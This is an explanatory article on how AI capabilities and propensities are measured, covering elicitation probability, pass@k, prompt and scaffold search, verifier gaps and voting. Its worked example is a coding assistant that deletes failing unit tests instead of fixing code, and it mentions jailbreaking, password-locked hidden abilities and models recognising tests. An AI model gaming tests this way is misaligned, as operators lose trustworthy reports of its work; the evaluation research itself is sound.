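# Maximum versus expected behavior in estimating AI capabilities and propensities

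## Two ways to summarize what a model does

Developers, governments and outside researchers test AI models before and after release, and most of their tests evaluate either capability or propensity. A capability evaluation estimates what a model can achieve, such as whether it can find a security flaw in a program or prove a theorem. A propensity evaluation estimates what a model tends to do, such as how often it agrees with a user who has the facts wrong or cheats on a programming task. In both, the evaluator puts the model into a number of situations, collects its responses and grades them. The two differ mostly in how the evaluator turns the grades into a single figure. Capability evaluators usually look for the best result they can get from the model over many phrasings, tools and attempts, while propensity evaluators usually average over situations they have chosen. The weight given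 to each situation affects the average but mostly does not affect the maximum.

### The elicitation probability

The models discussed here are mainly large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore respond differently to the same input. "Situation" here means everything the model has to go on when it acts: its instructions, the conversation so far, the tools it can call and the environment it works in. Strictly speaking, changing a single word creates a new situation.

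A grader then decides whether the response shows the behavior that the evaluator is counting. The grader may be a short program, a person, or another model with a written rubric. Write x for the situation, y for the response, and g(y) for the grade, which is 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability of x is the chance that one sampled response gets a 1:

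p(x) = Pr[ g(y) = 1 ], where y is a random response of the model to x.

The behavior can be anything a grader can mark. p(x) is a success rate if the behavior is "solves the problem" and a rate of misbehavior if it is "lies to the user". The definition does not distinguish capability from propensity. p(x) also depends on the situation and the grader as well as the model, so a stricter grader will lower it even if the model stays the same.

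An evaluator can't observe p(x) directly, so they estimate it by sampling responses and counting how many show the behavior. This works well when p(x) is 0.4 but badly when it is 0.0001, because 100 samples will then contain no instance of the behavior about 99% of the time. The glossary of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines performance as the observed value of a metric, and propensity as a property of a system that makes a particular behavior more likely. Under these definitions, a measured rate is evidence about a propensity, which is whatever in the model produces that rate.

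### A maximum and an average

Now take a set S of situations, each with its own p(x). The first summary is the largest value in the set:

M = max p(x), over all x in S.

For the second, give each situation a weight w(x), with no weight below zero and all of them adding up to 1, and take the weighted average:

R = Σ w(x) · p(x), over all x in S.

The situations and their weights form the reference distribution. If the weights come from actual use of the system, the reference distribution is called the deployment distribution. If you pick a situation at random according to the weights and sample one response, R is the chance that the response shows the behavior. M is the same chance when somebody who wants the behavior picks the situation.

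An invented example shows how much the two summaries can differ. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes a failing unit test (a small program that checks whether a piece of code works) instead of fixing the code. It faces four situations. In A, the bug is ordinary and has an ordinary fix. In B, the bug is hard. In C, no fix satisfies the instructions. In D, no fix satisfies them either, and the instructions add that only a clean test report matters. The first set of weights approximates everyday use, where nearly all cases are A, and the second weights all four situations equally.

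| Situation | p(x) | Weight in use | Contribution to the rate | Equal weight | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary bug | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 0.25 | 0.000025 |
| B: hard bug | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.000180 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| C: no valid fix | 0.4 | 0.0009 | 0.000360 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| D: no valid fix, only the report matters | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
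| **Rate R** | | | **0.000734 (about 0.07%)** | | **0.3425 (about 34%)** |
| **Maximum M** | | | **0.95** | | **0.95** |

The rate under equal weights is more than 450 times the rate under everyday weights, though the model is the same in both columns. The maximum stays at 0.95 because it doesn't depend on the weights (the proof and its conditions come later). A researcher who writes four test scenarios and averages the results has used equal weights, whether or not she thought of it as a choice. That weighting gives the 34% here, even though nobody's real work divides evenly among these four situations.

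In every million tasks in the everyday column, situation A comes up 990,000 times and yields about 99 deleted tests. B comes up 9,000 times and yields 180, C comes up 900 times and yields 360, and D comes up 100 times and yields 95. Almost half of the deletions come from situation C, which accounts for fewer than one task in a thousand. An evaluator who left C out because it was rare would report about half the true rate.

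### Two things that both go by "best"

"The model's best performance" can mean two things, and people often run them together. One is performance in the best situation, which is M. The other holds the situation fixed, draws several responses and keeps the best of them. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behavior is

1 − (1 − p(x))^n.

When the behavior is a correct answer, evaluators call the chance of seeing it at least once in k responses pass@k. In situation B, each response has a 2% chance of deleting the test. The chance of at least one deletion is 87% in 100 responses and 95% in 149. In situation A, it takes about 30,000 responses to reach 95%.

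The figure is 0.95 for both 149 draws in situation B and one draw in situation D, but for different reasons. In D the model deletes the test nearly every time, so anyone who knows about D can count on it. In B the model mostly does honest work, and one lapse turns up among the 149 draws. How much this difference matters depends on the behavior. Someone who wants a correct proof out of 149 attempts has to generate all of them and then recognize the correct one. If the concern is an agent wiping a database, one wipe does the damage even when the other 148 attempts are harmless.

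For any p(x) above zero, however small, the best-of-several figure approaches 1 as n grows, so it means very little unless the evaluator also states n. M doesn't change with n for a fixed set of situations, though it can rise when the evaluator adds new ones. Evaluators often try many prompts and sample many responses to each, and a reader needs to know both numbers to interpret the result.

### Maximum and typical performance in people

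Psychologists met the same problem decades earlier, in personnel selection. Lee Cronbach divided selection tests into those of maximum performance and those of typical performance. In a maximum-performance test, such as an ability test, the examiner encourages candidates to score as high as they can. Typical-performance tests investigate, as Cronbach wrote in 1960, "not what the person can do but what he does". Klehe and Latham (2008) quote that line in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, along with his example of courtesy, which employers want from an employee in her daily work and not only when she is on her best behavior.

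According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, psychologists mostly treat a personality trait as a person's average behavior and intelligence as the limit a person can reach with full effort. The paper gives the example of person A, who is talkative and assertive in most everyday situations, and person B, who is only moderately so. With the right motivation, B may be able to act more extraverted than A ever does. Which of them is "more extraverted" then depends on whether we compare their average or their maximum behavior.

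Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) extended the distinction from tests to job performance by studying supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items a cashier scanned and the number of voided entries per shift, and maximum performance by the same cashiers' speed and accuracy in several short timed sessions. They found little relation between the two, so a manager could learn little from the timed sessions about who was fast on an ordinary shift. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, later pooled the available studies and estimated a correlation of 0.42. This is a stronger relation, but it still means that less than a fifth of the variation in one measure goes along with variation in the other.

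Sackett and his colleagues also said that performance is "maximum" when workers know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Typical performance occurs over a long period, when workers are hardly aware of any evaluation and nobody has told them to try especially hard. Performance can also fall anywhere between the two. In theory, the conditions for maximum performance raise everyone's motivation to about the same high level, so the remaining differences between people come mostly from ability.

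Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this directly. They had 138 students look up product prices in two hardware retailers' online catalogues for an hour and a half. They made the task tedious on purpose by blocking the search function, and eight further volunteers walked out, calling it too strenuous or too boring. In the maximum condition, students worked harder, but their effort predicted their results less well, while their knowledge and search skill predicted them better. Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, among MBA students who rated one another's teamwork. Both ability and motivation predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance. This evidence is weaker because only 79 of the 167 students supplied the motivation measures, and the "maximum" period lasted five days, which is a long time to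 sustain maximum effort.

Studies in this field have also confused the two kinds of maximum. Klehe and Latham complain that several took the highest score a person had reached under ordinary conditions and labeled it maximum performance. Such a score is only the best of several samples in one situation. Sackett (2007) later defined maximum performance as the level a person can produce on demand, which excludes these scores. In his example, if he can make seven out of ten basketball free throws when he concentrates, then a streak of ten is luck and his maximum is still seven.

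The same arithmetic applies to AI models, and so does the warning that typical performance depends on ability as well as motivation. A model that never writes a working cyberattack may be disinclined to, or may not know how, and the rate is zero either way. Likewise, if a model's honesty stays constant while its knowledge grows, a larger share of its statements will be true, and a careless reader will mistake this for an improvement in honesty.

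The parallel with people is looser for maximum performance. Psychologists know roughly which situation brings out a person's best: tell them that someone is watching and ask them to try hard. Even so, *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* (2021), which describes a test of how people handle unfamiliar cultures, says it can't guarantee that its participants gave full effort, although they knew they were supposed to. With a model, nobody knows beforehand which wording or set of tools will bring out its best, so the evaluator has to search for them. Typical performance is also difficult to measure. Sackett's conditions require workers to be scarcely aware that they are being evaluated, and a model may be able to recognize a test from how it is written.

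### Which decisions each figure serves

Klehe and Latham cite earlier researchers' suggestion that employers are often disappointed in their hires because they select on a test of maximum performance but then get typical performance on the job. People who choose or regulate AI systems can also mistake maximum performance for typical performance, or the reverse.

"Could it do this?" is the right question when someone will search for a situation in which the model does it. An attacker who wants help with a break-in will try one prompt after another and doesn't care how the model treats the average user. A company building a product on a model will also search, tuning the instructions and tools until the model does the job well, and it wants to know how well the model can do it. M matters to both, and so does the best-of-several figure if they can make many attempts and tell which one succeeded.

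Asking how often a model will do something is right when nobody is steering it toward the behavior and the harm depends on the total number of occurrences. The operator of the coding assistant who expects a million tasks like those in the table can plan for about 734 deleted tests and decide whether to pay for a human check. This estimate is accurate only if the weights match the mix of tasks the operator receives. A second operator using the same model, whose customers mostly send in jobs of type C, should expect a deletion in about 40% of tasks.

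Models can also rank in opposite orders on the two questions. Suppose a second assistant has an elicitation probability of 0.005 in all four situations. Its rate is 0.5% however the situations are weighted, or 5,000 deletions per million tasks, nearly seven times as many as the first assistant in everyday use. Its maximum is also 0.005, compared with 0.95 for the first assistant. An operator who worries about damage in everyday use should prefer the first assistant, while one who worries that a saboteur might write the instructions should prefer the second.

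## How a best performance is found by sampling and search

An evaluator who wants to know a model's best performance has to search for it. She picks a prompt and a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts), samples several responses to each task, scores them and keeps the best. Then she reads the failures, changes the prompt or the scaffold, and samples again. She stops when her changes no longer help or the budget runs out, then runs the best setup on tasks she set aside for this final test.

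The repeated drawing obeys simple mathematics. The revising doesn't, and evaluators rely on written protocols and a good deal of judgment for it.

### The chance of at least one success

If p is the elicitation probability of a correct answer to one problem in one fixed setup, k independent responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a whole benchmark, evaluators average this over the problems. The average is the expected share of problems solved at least once in k tries, which many papers call coverage.

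*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. On three example problems, a single sample had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of being correct. With 100 samples, at least one correct solution is practically certain for the first two problems and has a 39% chance for the third.

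To estimate pass@k, an evaluator could draw exactly k responses and see whether any of them passes, but the answer would vary a lot from one try to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures.

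Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and we want to estimate pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Substituting 2/10 for p in the first formula gives a biased estimate of 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67.

This plug-in formula amounts to drawing five times from the ten recorded samples and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can come up twice. But pass@5 is about five separate responses. Any five different samples from the ten meet that condition, so the share of such groups in which all five fail is, on average, exactly (1 − p)^5.

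If p really is 0.2, the right answer is 0.67. But the evaluator only sees c, and with p = 0.2 she will often see one success or three instead of two. If she repeated the ten-sample experiment many times, the plug-in estimates would average 0.59, while the estimates from the formula of Chen and colleagues would average 0.67, the true value. The plug-in average is too low because pass@5 climbs steeply when p is small and then flattens, so guessing p too low lowers the estimate more than guessing it too high by the same amount raises it.

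The best sampling settings also depend on k. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more random. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. More randomness makes responses worse on average but more varied, and pass@k depends only on whether at least one of them works.

### Why coverage grows slowly

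In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled much more heavily, drawing up to 10,000 responses per problem from models that were mostly small even then. Pythia-160M, a very weak model, gave the right answer to 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample and to 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real bugs from public code repositories, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The Pythia models, however, solved none of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

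In many of these experiments, each tenfold increase in samples added a roughly constant number of points to coverage. Brown and colleagues modeled the curves with the formula log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, which fit most tasks well but fit one model's formal proofs poorly.

This slow growth is puzzling because the chance of failing every time on any single problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for individual problems and found that the average improves slowly because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. The table below shows the effect on an invented benchmark of four problems. Each cell gives the chance that every sample fails.

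| Success chance per sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Average failure | 81% | 57% | 32% | 9% |
| Coverage | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Each problem goes from almost never being solved to almost always being solved as the number of samples grows by a few powers of ten. The problems make this change one after another, so coverage rises by about 24 percentage points with every tenfold increase in samples. Past 10,000 samples, only the last problem remains, and the average failure rate also falls exponentially.

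The slow decline can continue indefinitely only if the benchmark contains ever harder problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate after k attempts falls as a power law, k^(−b), if the density of problems with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. For instance, if success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1).

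The same pattern appeared in data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Repeated attempts succeeded on all 159 prompts within the sampling budget, so no nearly impossible prompts slowed the decline in the attacks' average failure rate, and it fell faster than any power law.

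If the spread of difficulties determines the curve, an evaluator could estimate the spread from a few samples and forecast pass@k for a much larger k. Schaeffer and colleagues did this on artificial data, and their error was about a tenth of that from ordinary curve fitting. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the forecast by allocating more of the samples to the harder problems.

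These forecasts depend on an assumed distribution of success probabilities across problems, and *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that testing more problems doesn't remove the need for that assumption. Suppose we draw one sample for each of a million problems and half of the samples succeed. If every problem has a success probability of 0.5, pass@2 is 75%, but if half the problems are always solved and half never are, pass@2 is 50%. The data look the same in both cases. In general, n samples per problem don't determine pass@k for k above n, however many problems there are.

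### Retries with current models

Recent models solve far more tasks on the first attempt, and retries still raise the total, though by considerably more for some models than others. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) 250 software security weaknesses to repair, with four attempts at each. The four leading agents scored within three percentage points of each other on a single attempt, but the share of tasks they solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) ranged from 72.8% to 79.2%.

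GPT-6 Astra had the lowest pass@4 of the four even though it was the most consistent agent in the test. It passed 138 tasks on all four attempts and another 44 on only some. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 132 every time and another 66 sometimes, so it gained more from retries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 6.6 points behind Astra on a single attempt but slightly ahead on pass@4, at 73.6%.

On the game-building tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, Astra solved 11 of 29 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. It solved ten of the 18 on all three attempts. Most of the gain came from the second attempt, but three attempts are too few to tell whether the number solved had levelled off.

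Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 in October 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once grew more slowly than the logarithm of the number of runs and seemed to level off below 50%. This suggests that many of the problems were out of practical reach for GPT-5 in that setup, even with more runs. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so this was not a limit on AI in general.

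Pooling the results of different models solves more tasks than rerunning one model. All the model runs Epoch had on file had together solved 57% of FrontierMath. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 tasks. All three solved the same 159, but together they solved 226 different tasks. Someone with access to several models can therefore achieve more than the best single model's score indicates.

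### Searching over prompts and scaffolds

So far the prompt and the scaffold have stayed fixed, but small changes to them can greatly affect measured performance. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, cites a 2023 study of open models in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites an Anthropic report that relabeling the answer options or adding a space could change accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

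In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, summarized its practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break the task into parts, and can give it a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They can also generate several responses and choose the best, put the model in a scaffold that lets it revise its work, or have several copies criticize one another. Each experiment starts from a baseline and a pilot study. The researchers look for glaring failures and fix them, try every prompting technique that might help, and record both what worked and what didn't.

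The nonprofit METR, which tests what AI agents can do, gives more explicit guidelines about when to stop (METR, 2024). Its evaluators divide the tasks into a development set, for trying out improvements, and a test set, saved for the final measurement. They start with a model that has had at least basic fine-tuning (further training) for following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best scaffold they have. Then they sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

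METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, the software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds in a way that a little fine-tuning would stop. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A failure is a tradeoff if the fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step very carefully, but other tasks may need that care.

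The evaluators work on the development set until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and all the other major types. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, they may instead stop after tackling the five most important causes. On the test set, they still repair spurious failures or count those runs as successes, but they leave real failures alone. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. In the example protocol that METR (2024) published alongside the guidelines, the standard is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score.

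It also sets a minimum budget for the model of computing worth twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. A developer that needs to show a model is below some danger threshold should repeat the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies wholly below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it.

METR described its elicitation guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, nonetheless refers readers to METR's protocol for testing agents.

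In an early experiment with 195 tasks, METR (2024) found that the training OpenAI gave GPT-4 after pretraining raised an agent's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent generate eight candidate actions at every step and take the one that a second model rated highest. This raised the rate only to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two popular scaffolds of the time did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. These results are for a model from 2023, but they suggest that a more elaborate setup may perform worse than a simple one, so evaluators need to test each change.

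Software can now do part of the search. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) studies programs that propose and test new scaffolds automatically. The researchers compared the scaffolds from one such run on 300 question-answering tasks, with 128 attempts at each task. The scaffold with the highest pass@1 wasn't the one with the highest pass@128. A search that keeps the scaffold that does best on a single attempt can therefore discard the one that would solve the most tasks with retries.

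Trying many setups also tends to inflate the best one's measured success rate. If twenty prompts each have a true success rate of 30% and an evaluator draws ten samples with each, the highest measured rate will be about 58% on average. The evaluator therefore has to draw fresh samples with the winning prompt before reporting its rate. METR gets fresh samples from a separate test set, which also helps it identify prompts that only suit the tasks they were developed on.

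### Successes settle more than failures

"The system can do this task" means that some setup and some number of attempts within the budget will produce a correct result. One confirmed success proves this even if later attempts fail, but it may be weak evidence of how reliably the system would succeed again.

A success shows capability only if it isn't due to luck or memorization. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gets at least one right answer in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Brown and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solved if the final answer was correct, so luck may account for some of Pythia-160M's 57%. A model may also have seen the solution in training. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* (2026) presents 68 problems that had no known solution in August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorized the solutions.

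Evaluators can also create false successes by excusing real failures as spurious. A run counted as a success this way doesn't show that the model can do the task, and METR's *Autonomy evals guide* points out that its procedure will overestimate a model if evaluators make this mistake.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model fails m times in a row in one setup, we can say with 95% confidence that its success chance there is below about 3/m. After a hundred failures, the success chance could still be 3%, and at that rate someone who makes a few hundred attempts would very likely succeed. With four attempts per task, as in CWE-bench, the evidence is much weaker. An agent that solves a task half the time will fail all four attempts in about 6% of cases, so some of the 68 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed may be within its ability.

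Even this bound covers only the setup that the evaluator tried. A different prompt has its own chance of success, and a thousand failures with the first prompt put no limit on that chance. Some failures have nothing to do with ability. UK AISI researchers reviewed 6,390 transcripts of agent tests and found refusals and faulty use of tools among the problems (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, 2025).

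Epoch AI's 2026 tests of GPT-5.4 show how later attempts can overturn a negative result. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in one of ten extra runs on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the model solved a problem that no model had solved before. It also reports that the Pro version solved none of Epoch's open research problems. Someone later got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of them, and the mathematician who had contributed the problem confirmed the solution. According to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, a second-hand summary, three other models solved the same problem once they had a general-purpose scaffold. Epoch's initial finding that the Pro version solved none of the open problems was accurate for the attempts it had made, but it underestimated what the model could do.

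Researchers can test how often searches miss an ability by hiding one in a model. *The Elicitation Game* trains models to perform a task only when the prompt contains a password, and then tries to bring out the ability with standard elicitation techniques. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they can attribute any failure to find it to the search. METR suggests the same check for its own procedure. With an ordinary model, researchers can't know what the search missed, so METR asks developers to add a safety margin to the measured score and, ideally, to let a second team try to beat that score.

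## When a correct answer is produced but cannot be picked out

Benchmark designers can calculate pass@k because they have the answer key. Someone with a new problem may also get a correct answer among k responses, but she has no key and must decide which response to use.

A verifier is whatever makes that decision. It can be a set of unit tests, a proof checker, a person, a vote among the responses, or another model that scores each one. An oracle is a verifier that accepts every correct response and no wrong ones, so oracle best-of-n has a success rate equal to pass@n. Best-of-n with a real verifier usually has a lower success rate, and the difference is called the verifier gap.

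*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, produced at least one correct answer on 98% of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. The most common answer was correct on only about 43% of the problems.

### The false-positive ceiling

Suppose the verifier only accepts or rejects, and we draw responses until it accepts one. Each response is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability t, its true positive rate, and a wrong response with probability f, its false positive rate.

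On any draw, the chance of accepting a correct response is pt and the chance of accepting a wrong one is (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects the response and we draw again, with the same chances as before. The response we end up with is therefore correct with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. If a verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones, the accepted response is correct 69% of the time when p is 0.1, but only 17% of the time when p is 0.01. In the second case, 1,000 responses contain about 10 correct ones, which all pass, and 990 wrong ones, of which about 50 pass.

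Iyengar shows that if we stop after n samples, the chance of getting a correct response is this ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them. The table gives the results for p = 0.01 and the same verifier.

| Samples allowed | Oracle succeeds | Real verifier: correct answer | Real verifier: wrong answer | Real verifier: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
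| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 17% | 83% | almost 0 |

The verifier gap is only two percentage points with ten samples but 83 points with a thousand, so a small trial would give little indication of how large the gap becomes.

The ceiling is lowest on the problems that heavy sampling adds to pass@k, because p, the chance that a single response is correct, is tiny on those problems. For the accepted response to be correct 90% of the time at p = 0.01, the verifier can accept at most about one in 900 wrong responses. At p = 0.0001, it can accept at most about one in 90,000.

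Rejecting correct responses does less harm. If f is zero, even a verifier that rejects most correct responses will eventually accept one, and it will never accept an incorrect one. If f is above zero, a lower t lowers the ceiling. In the example with p = 0.1, halving t reduces it from 69% to 53%. False rejections also hurt when there are few responses to choose from. Iyengar studied an agent that fixes software bugs, with another model as the verifier. With one attempt per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of them without the verifier and 25.1% with it, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to use instead.

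### Unit tests that miss bugs

The size of the false-positive problem depends on the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured it on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval (the 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex) and MBPP (a collection of simple tasks). They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then ran the much larger hidden test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which passing programs were really correct.

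One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also converted every number to an integer. The function passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For many weak models, even a passing program was less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt. Resampling such a model until a program passes those tests therefore can't match a single response from GPT-4o, however many samples are drawn. Much of the effect came from the tasks with the poorest tests.

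In the same data, Iyengar found that tests catch a strong model's mistakes less often than a weak model's. On HumanEval, wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests 1.5% of the time, and wrong programs from GPT-4o passed 31% of the time. A smaller share of the strong model's passing programs can still be wrong, because it writes few wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, with those two false positive rates. In 1,000 attempts, the strong model produces 900 correct programs and 31 wrong ones that pass, so about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The weak model produces 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. An evaluator therefore has to measure f separately for each model.

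### When a wrong answer costs something

So far this section has counted a wrong answer the same as no answer. In practice a wrong answer may be worse, since a program with a hidden bug can do damage that a missing program can't. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program one point, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests, and gave zero when nothing passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own.

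A simplified model in the same paper, using numbers measured for Llama 3.1 8B, shows why there is a limit. About 58% of the tasks are easy, and an attempt at one is correct 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The following table shows what happens on each attempt, counting only tasks where no program has passed yet.

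| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

Most easy tasks drop out after the first attempt because a program passes. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, and on those a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, an attempt is worthwhile only while a passing program is correct more than half the time, so we should stop after two attempts. If the penalty is four times the reward, a passing program has to be correct more than 80% of the time, and only the first attempt qualifies. If it is ten times the reward, the threshold is 91% and we shouldn't try at all.

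The best limit on attempts varies a good deal between models. In the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly with further attempts, so when the penalty was low, many more attempts were worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user chooses the threshold for accepting an answer. A stricter threshold lowers both t and f. The verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows t for every value of f. A user who can draw more samples can set a stricter threshold, so a fixed f no longer limits her. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out what limits her instead.

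Their answer is the slope of the curve at its lower left end, where the threshold is so strict that the verifier accepts almost nothing. Call the slope r. It is roughly how many times more likely a correct response is than a wrong one to get a top score. With unlimited samples, accuracy approaches

rp / (rp + 1 − p).

If r is 20 and p is 0.01, the limit is 17%, as in the earlier example, where t/f was also 20. If r is 1,000, the limit is 91%. Accuracy can reach 100% if some correct responses score higher than every wrong one. Drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score has the same limit, but resampling until a response clears the threshold reaches it with less computation.

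Accuracy with few samples depends on whether the verifier gives obviously bad responses low scores, while accuracy with many depends on which responses get the very highest scores. A verifier can do well at one and badly at the other. Dorner and colleagues proved that we generally can't predict accuracy with many samples from accuracy with few. Even if we assume that the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, the same early results can be consistent with accuracy never improving further or with it reaching 100%. When they tested different verifiers on a grade-school mathematics question, accuracy was similar at first and then diverged as the number of samples grew.

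This makes the usable figure harder to forecast than pass@k, which researchers can extrapolate if they know how difficulty varies across problems. Measuring the verifier's mistakes helps. Iyengar used 32 labeled samples per problem to predict success at up to 8,192 samples with a simulated verifier that accepts or rejects each response. The predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for extending a fitted curve. But the fitted curve did better on real software bugs, where the system kept the highest-scoring response.

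### Why votes level off

Voting is popular for problems with short answers because it needs no separate verifier. But suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. As the number of votes grows, the chance of success falls from 30% with a single response toward zero, because the more common wrong answer wins almost every time.

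With enough samples, voting solves exactly the problems where the model's most common answer is correct. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) use this to explain why voting stops improving while pass@k keeps rising, and say that the vote settles within a few dozen samples. They also quote Brown and colleagues, who found that voting and reward models (models trained to score responses) both level off after several hundred samples.

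*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an extreme case from AIME, a mathematics competition. Of 200 solutions to one problem sampled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, only one gave the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. Voting would not have selected 601 with any reasonable number of samples. Across the paper's 15 AIME problems, voting among 10,000 responses did no better than voting among 50.

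### Using the verifier during the search

A verifier can also guide the model partway through a solution. In a beam search, the model writes several versions of the next step, the verifier ranks the partial solutions, and the model continues only the few ranked highest. This should save computation on hard problems, where most complete solutions would be wrong.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared verifier-guided search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. Both methods were scored by pass@k, so the verifier didn't have to choose a final answer. On grade-school problems, search with one kind of verifier led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced a single solution. Plain sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, with a different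 verifier, search fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

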